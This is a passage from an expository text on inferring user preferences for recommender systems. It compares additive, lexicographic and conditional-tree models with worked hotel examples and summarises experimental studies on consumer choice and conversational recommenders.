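| Conclusion | Only a ranking | Additive value function | Lexicographic | Single attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (luxury, city, no pool) ≥ (medium, not city, no pool) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
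| (medium, city, no pool) ≥ (luxury, not city, pool) | no | no | yes | yes |
| (budget, city, no pool) ≥ (luxury, city, pool) | no | no | no | yes |

When the set of alternatives is finite, each class of models contains the next, so a "yes" stays a "yes" further to the right.

Conditional trees with one attribute per node do not fit into this sequence. They can represent all lexicographic models and the diner who matches her wine to her soup, whom no additive function fits, but not most people who make trade-offs. In Wilson's example, lexicographic inference concludes that (budget, city, pool) is at least as good as (luxury, not city, pool). A program that allows trees cannot draw this conclusion, because a tree can put Quality first, with medium and luxury tied above budget, and rank the luxury hotel higher.

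The cost of a stronger assumption is that more of the conclusions can be false. Take the user who gives a hotel 2 points for luxury, 3 for the centre and 4 for a pool. Her preferences fit all three statements, so we can check each conclusion against her totals:

| Assumption | Pairs decided, out of 66 | Right for this user | Wrong for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a ranking | 12 | 12 | 0 |
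| Additive value function | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Lexicographic | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| Single attribute | 66 | 33 | 33 |

The lexicographic assumption decides 20 pairs that the additive one leaves open and gets 13 of them right, compared with about 10 by chance. The single-attribute assumption decides another 24 pairs, all as ties, and gets 20 wrong. It also implies that she doesn't care about pools, which is wrong in six more pairs.

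This user may be an unusually bad case, because Wilson devised her as a counterexample. All 42 lexicographic conclusions could be true of someone who does put location first. How much a program should assume therefore depends partly on how many people choose in each way.

### How people choose

Jedidi and Kohli (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, studied preferences for personal computers. Their procedure looks for a lexicographic rule, either the standard one or one of two variants, that accounts for a person's comparisons between pairs of computers. A further test distinguishes people who follow such rules from people who add up weighted scores. Two thirds of the subjects used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard one.

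The second figure is the relevant one for the algorithms in the lexicographic section, which assume that a person finishes with one attribute before looking at the next. Later studies use a looser rule that ranks single values by importance instead of whole attributes. *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* (Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich, 2009) gives the example of a person choosing a holiday in Spain, France or Italy, who can fly or drive. She likes the two Spanish holidays best, and would rather fly there than drive. She then ranks flying to France, flying to Italy, driving to France and driving to Italy, in that order.

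No standard lexicographic model produces this ranking. If the country comes first, France by car must rank above Italy by plane. If transport comes first, France by plane must rank above Spain by car. The looser rule sorts holidays first on whether they are in Spain, then on whether they are by plane, and then on whether they are in France, which produces this ranking.

A program can allow for the looser rule by treating every value as a separate yes-or-no attribute and running the same lexicographic algorithm. This makes the class of models larger, so fewer conclusions follow. If budget, medium and luxury become three attributes, the three hotel statements determine the preference for 26 pairs instead of 42, because the user might now care first about whether a hotel is a budget one. That is only four more pairs than under the additive assumption, and the conclusions about all four are wrong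 for the user with 2, 3 and 4 points.

Evidence for the looser rule is mixed. Dieckmann and colleagues report that when Yee and colleagues asked people to rank 32 smartphones, the rule predicted held-out comparisons better than two weighted-sum methods did. When Yee and colleagues reanalysed older data in which people had rated products instead of ranking them, the rule did slightly worse than a weighted-sum method.

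Dieckmann and colleagues then tested both kinds of task on the same 142 people, mostly recruited among business students in Germany. Each person ranked 18 ski jackets by repeatedly picking a favourite from those that were left, and also rated them one at a time from 0 to 100. The jackets differed in price, waterproofness and four yes-or-no features such as an adjustable hood. For each person, the researchers fitted both models to 16 jackets and predicted the comparisons that involved the other two, and they repeated this for all 153 ways of leaving out two jackets. These are the shares of comparisons that each model got wrong:

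| | Ranking task | Rating task |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| Looser lexicographic rule | 18.7% | 20.3% |

The weighted sum predicted better on average, but the lexicographic rule did better for 35% of people in the ranking task and 25% in the rating task. Of the 50 people it predicted better in the ranking task, only 16 were also predicted better by it in the rating task, and chance alone would produce about 13. A program therefore can't classify a customer as lexicographic from one kind of question and rely on that when it asks another kind. Expertise didn't help to identify these people either, since the weighted sum also did better for the 27 ski instructors in the sample.

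Dieckmann and colleagues suggest that the smartphones gave a different result because there were more of them and they had more features, which makes trade-offs harder to work out. Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, note that shoppers can face even larger choices, such as the more than 6,000 tablets Amazon had for sale on the day they looked. A shopper who filters these by screen size, then brand, then weight is following a lexicographic rule. In the paper's experiment on tablet choices, individual lexicographic rules fitted and predicted people's choices substantially better than a logit model, a standard statistical model that adds up the values of the features.

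The ski jacket rankings also show that people seldom fit a model exactly. Even the lexicographic order that agreed best with a person's ranking of 16 jackets got 10.3% of the pairs wrong on average, or about 12 out of 120. A program that had to satisfy the whole ranking would usually find no model. Finding the rule that violates the fewest comparisons is much harder than checking whether some rule satisfies them all. Kohli and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard by showing that it includes the problem of combining many conflicting rankings into one.

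### Experiments with recommender systems

An assumption that is false for many people can still be useful if it helps them find what they want. *Supporting product selection with query editing recommendations* (Bridge and Ricci, 2007) describes a program that advises a shopper who searches a catalogue by editing her query until she finds a product she wants. The program infers constraints on her utility function from the queries she tries, predicts which queries she is likely to try next, and warns her about those that no product matches. In experiments, this advice greatly reduced the number of queries a user needed to find her best product. The inferences also shortened the advice, because the program could leave out queries she was unlikely to try.

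In *Preference dominance reasoning for conversational recommender systems*, Trabelsi, Wilson and colleagues (2011) compared two model classes for a similar adviser, weighted sums of features and a generalized form of lexicographic order. With either class, the program suggested only options that it could not infer to be worse than another, and it gave far less advice than systems that do no such reasoning.

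Trabelsi, Wilson and Bridge (2013), in *Comparative Preferences Induction Methods for Conversational Recommenders*, instead kept one model class, conditional trees, and varied how much the program reads into each choice. Suppose a user picks (luxury, city, no pool) from a list that also contains (medium, city, pool) and (luxury, not city, pool). The four methods turn this choice into different statements:

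| Method | Statements that the program adds |
|---|---|
| Basic | The chosen hotel is at least as good as each rejected one |
| Lex-Basic | (luxury, no pool) ≥ (medium, pool) for hotels in the same location; (city, no pool) ≥ (not city, pool) for hotels of the same quality |
| Every-Selected-Value | luxury ≥ medium, city ≥ not city, and no pool ≥ pool, each all else equal |
| Cond-Selected-Value | no pool ≥ pool, all else equal |

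Basic records only what the user did. Lex-Basic drops the values that the two hotels share, so her choice between two hotels in the centre also counts for hotels outside it. This step is always valid for a lexicographic user, and Wilson describes the method as an approximation to lexicographic inference. Every-Selected-Value goes much further and assumes that she likes each feature of the chosen hotel at least as much as the corresponding features of the others, even though she may have accepted the lack of a pool for the sake of luxury and location. Cond-Selected-Value makes this assumption only for values that none of the rejected hotels has.

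The experiment used random products with ten features of three values each, and simulated users who always chose the product they liked best. In the first step, the program showed nine products. In later steps, it showed up to nine that it could not infer to be worse than another, together with the user's previous choice. A dialogue ended when she reached her best product, when she had chosen the same product three times, or when no products remained. Half the users had random weights for the features and half had random conditional trees. The results are averages over 1,000 dialogues for each method and type of user:

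| Method | Weights: products discarded | Weights: steps | Weights: shortfall | Trees: products discarded | Trees: steps | Trees: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.0% | 6.1 | 0.068% | 18.7% | 9.6 | 0.187% |
| Lex-Basic | 27.7% | 5.6 | 0.064% | 64.8% | 5.5 | 0.642% |
| Every-Selected-Value | 55.1% | 4.9 | 0.052% | 74.7% | 4.4 | 0.646% |
| Cond-Selected-Value | 0.4% | 6.1 | 0.069% | 1.3% | 11.2 | 0.640% |

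The shortfall is how far the user's final product fell below the best one available. Every method in the table took less than 0.05 milliseconds on average to check which products were worse than others, so speed is no reason to prefer one method over another.

For users with trees, Lex-Basic cut the dialogue from 9.6 steps to 5.5 but more than tripled the shortfall. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that Basic had the smallest shortfall because it is the most cautious. But Cond-Selected-Value discarded far fewer products and still had a shortfall of 0.640%, so the number of discarded products can't be the whole explanation. Whether the added statements are true probably matters too. Basic adds only true statements, because the users choose what they prefer. The other methods can add false ones for users with trees, because these users' preference about one feature may depend on another.

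For users with weights, a value that two products share never affects which one is better, so the statements that Lex-Basic adds are also true. Lex-Basic shortened the dialogue for these users without increasing the shortfall. Every-Selected-Value did even better, although many of its statements must have been false. However, the methods differ very little in shortfall for these users, and real shoppers are less consistent than simulated ones.

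False conclusions do little harm in this kind of dialogue because the user's previous choice stays on the screen. The program can hide a better product from her, but she keeps the one she has found. The saved steps are easier to notice than this harm, since each step means looking through about ten products.

### Choosing one likely model

A program can also avoid assuming a model class by allowing any ranking and then picking the single most likely one. *Unstructuring User Preferences* (Domshlak and Joachims, 2012) describes an early method of this kind, first presented in 2005. Domshlak and Joachims wanted users to be able to make any sort of statement, without the program needing information about which attributes affect one another.

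Their method gives a weight to every combination of attribute values, including single values, and scores an alternative by adding up the weights of all the combinations it contains:

> U(a) = sum of w(S), for every combination S of values that a has

For example, the score of (luxury, city, no pool) is the sum of seven weights: three for the single values, three for the pairs and one for the whole description. Because each complete description has its own weight, the model can represent any ranking, so ordinary inference would yield only the preferences that follow from chaining stated ones together. Domshlak and Joachims instead choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares for which U(a) ≥ U(b) + 1 holds for every stated preference a > b. These are the most probable weights if we assume beforehand that each weight follows a bell curve centred on zero.

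Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about 3.5 billion combinations, but the program doesn't have to list them. Two alternatives that share s values have 2ˢ − 1 combinations in common, and the program can calculate all the scores from these counts. Domshlak and Joachims use a version of this formula with adjustable parameters, which gives smaller combinations more influence.

We can work out what the method does with statement 1 from the hotel example, read as a strict preference. Up to a constant factor, the score of a hotel is 2ˢ − 2ᵗ, where s is the number of values it shares with the preferred hotel, (luxury, city, no pool), and t is the number it shares with the rejected one, (medium, not city, pool). The method thus favours whatever resembles the hotel she chose:

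| Hotel | s | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (luxury, city, no pool) | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| (budget, city, no pool) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (luxury, city, pool) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (medium, city, no pool) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (luxury, not city, pool) | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| (medium, not city, pool) | 0 | 3 | −7 |

From this one statement, the method ranks 59 of the 66 pairs of hotels and leaves seven ties. Lexicographic inference derives nothing new from the same statement. But some of the method's answers are doubtful. For example, it places a central budget hotel without a pool above a central luxury hotel with one, because the rejected hotel had a pool and the user has said nothing about budget hotels. More statements would correct this, but the ranking doesn't show which parts are based on what she said.

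Domshlak and Joachims tested the method on EachMovie, a collection of film ratings by 72,916 people. They used 500 ratings from each of the 45 people with the most ratings. Since the data contained no general statements, a learning program extracted rules from each person's ratings, such as a preference for thrillers from the 1980s over horror films that are not classics. The method then combined the rules into one ranking of the films. It put about 27% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for a random ranking and 24% for the full set of extracted rules, which did not have to form a consistent ranking. Processing 64 rules took less than a tenth of a second. Because the rules came from the users' own ratings, the test mainly measures how well the method turns statements into a ranking, and is weaker evidence of how well it would work with statements people give a program directly.

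### Guarantees, coverage and errors

If a program has to rank everything, choosing one model has a clear advantage. Suppose ordinary inference makes no errors but decides only some of the pairs, and the program orders the rest at random. The program gets half of those wrong, so inference must decide at least 46% of all pairs to keep the error rate down to 27%. In Montazery and Wilson's experiments on ridesharing and cars, ordinary inference with weighted sums decided only 8% and 12% of pairs. Ordering the rest at random would give error rates of 46% and 44%. The film ratings are different data, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

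The case for inference is strongest when a program can leave a question open. Mr Becault, who is hiring a sales manager, can interview two candidates again if his statements don't decide between them, whereas a single model would rank them anyway. With inference, the program can also identify which questions are still worth asking and trace a conclusion back to the statements behind it.

Inference guarantees true conclusions only for users whose preferences belong to the model class, and the ski-jacket study suggests that few people fit a lexicographic rule exactly. A weak assumption makes the guarantee safer, but then preferences can be inferred for only a few pairs of options. Covering more pairs brings a risk of error, either because a small model class may exclude the user's true preferences or because a program that chooses a single model may choose the wrong one among those that fit.

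A probability distribution over models can express some of this risk by letting the program report, for example, an 80% probability that a user prefers one hotel to another. An inferred preference has probability 1 under any distribution over the models that fit, while a preference between an undecided pair usually has a probability between 0 and 1. The program could also spread the probability over several classes of models, for example by giving the standard lexicographic rule an initial probability of one fifth, as in Jedidi and Kohli's sample.

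The probabilities for undecided pairs depend on the program's starting distribution, and there may be little reason to choose one distribution over another. Suppose two products score (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the program treats every weight between 0 and 1 for the first criterion as equally likely. Each product is then better with probability ½. If we measure the first criterion in units half as large, the scores become (20, 0) and (0, 10), and the first product is better whenever its weight is above ⅓. Its probability rises to ⅔, although neither the products nor the user has changed. The starting distribution matters less when the user has stated many preferences, but preference inference is most needed when the user has stated few.

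The two approaches can be combined. If a single model satisfies all the statements and belongs to the class, its ranking includes every inferred preference. A program can therefore use that model to rank all the hotels and mark the pairs that every other such model orders the same way. This no longer works if the single model can violate some statements, as in a version that Domshlak and Joachims use for contradictory input, although that version made fewer errors on the films.

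### Using several assumptions at once

The four classes in the first table are nested, so a program can test a preference under a weak assumption first and move to a stronger one only if the preference doesn't follow. Each conclusion then comes with the weakest assumption that supports it. The additive class is often a better starting point than a bare ranking, though, because general all-else-equal rules make inference from a bare ranking PSPACE-complete.

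The program can then require more support for decisions that are harder to undo. A strong assumption is enough to decide which options to show first, where a mistake only makes the user scroll further. Removing an option is riskier, since the user may never learn that it existed. In the hotel example, the program could safely leave out (medium, not city, no pool) as long as it shows (luxury, city, no pool), because that conclusion follows even from a bare ranking. It could show (medium, city, no pool) before (luxury, not city, pool), but it should keep both, because their order depends on the lexicographic assumption. It has no good reason to treat a budget hotel in the centre as equal to a luxury one with a pool, unless it has other evidence that the user cares only about location.
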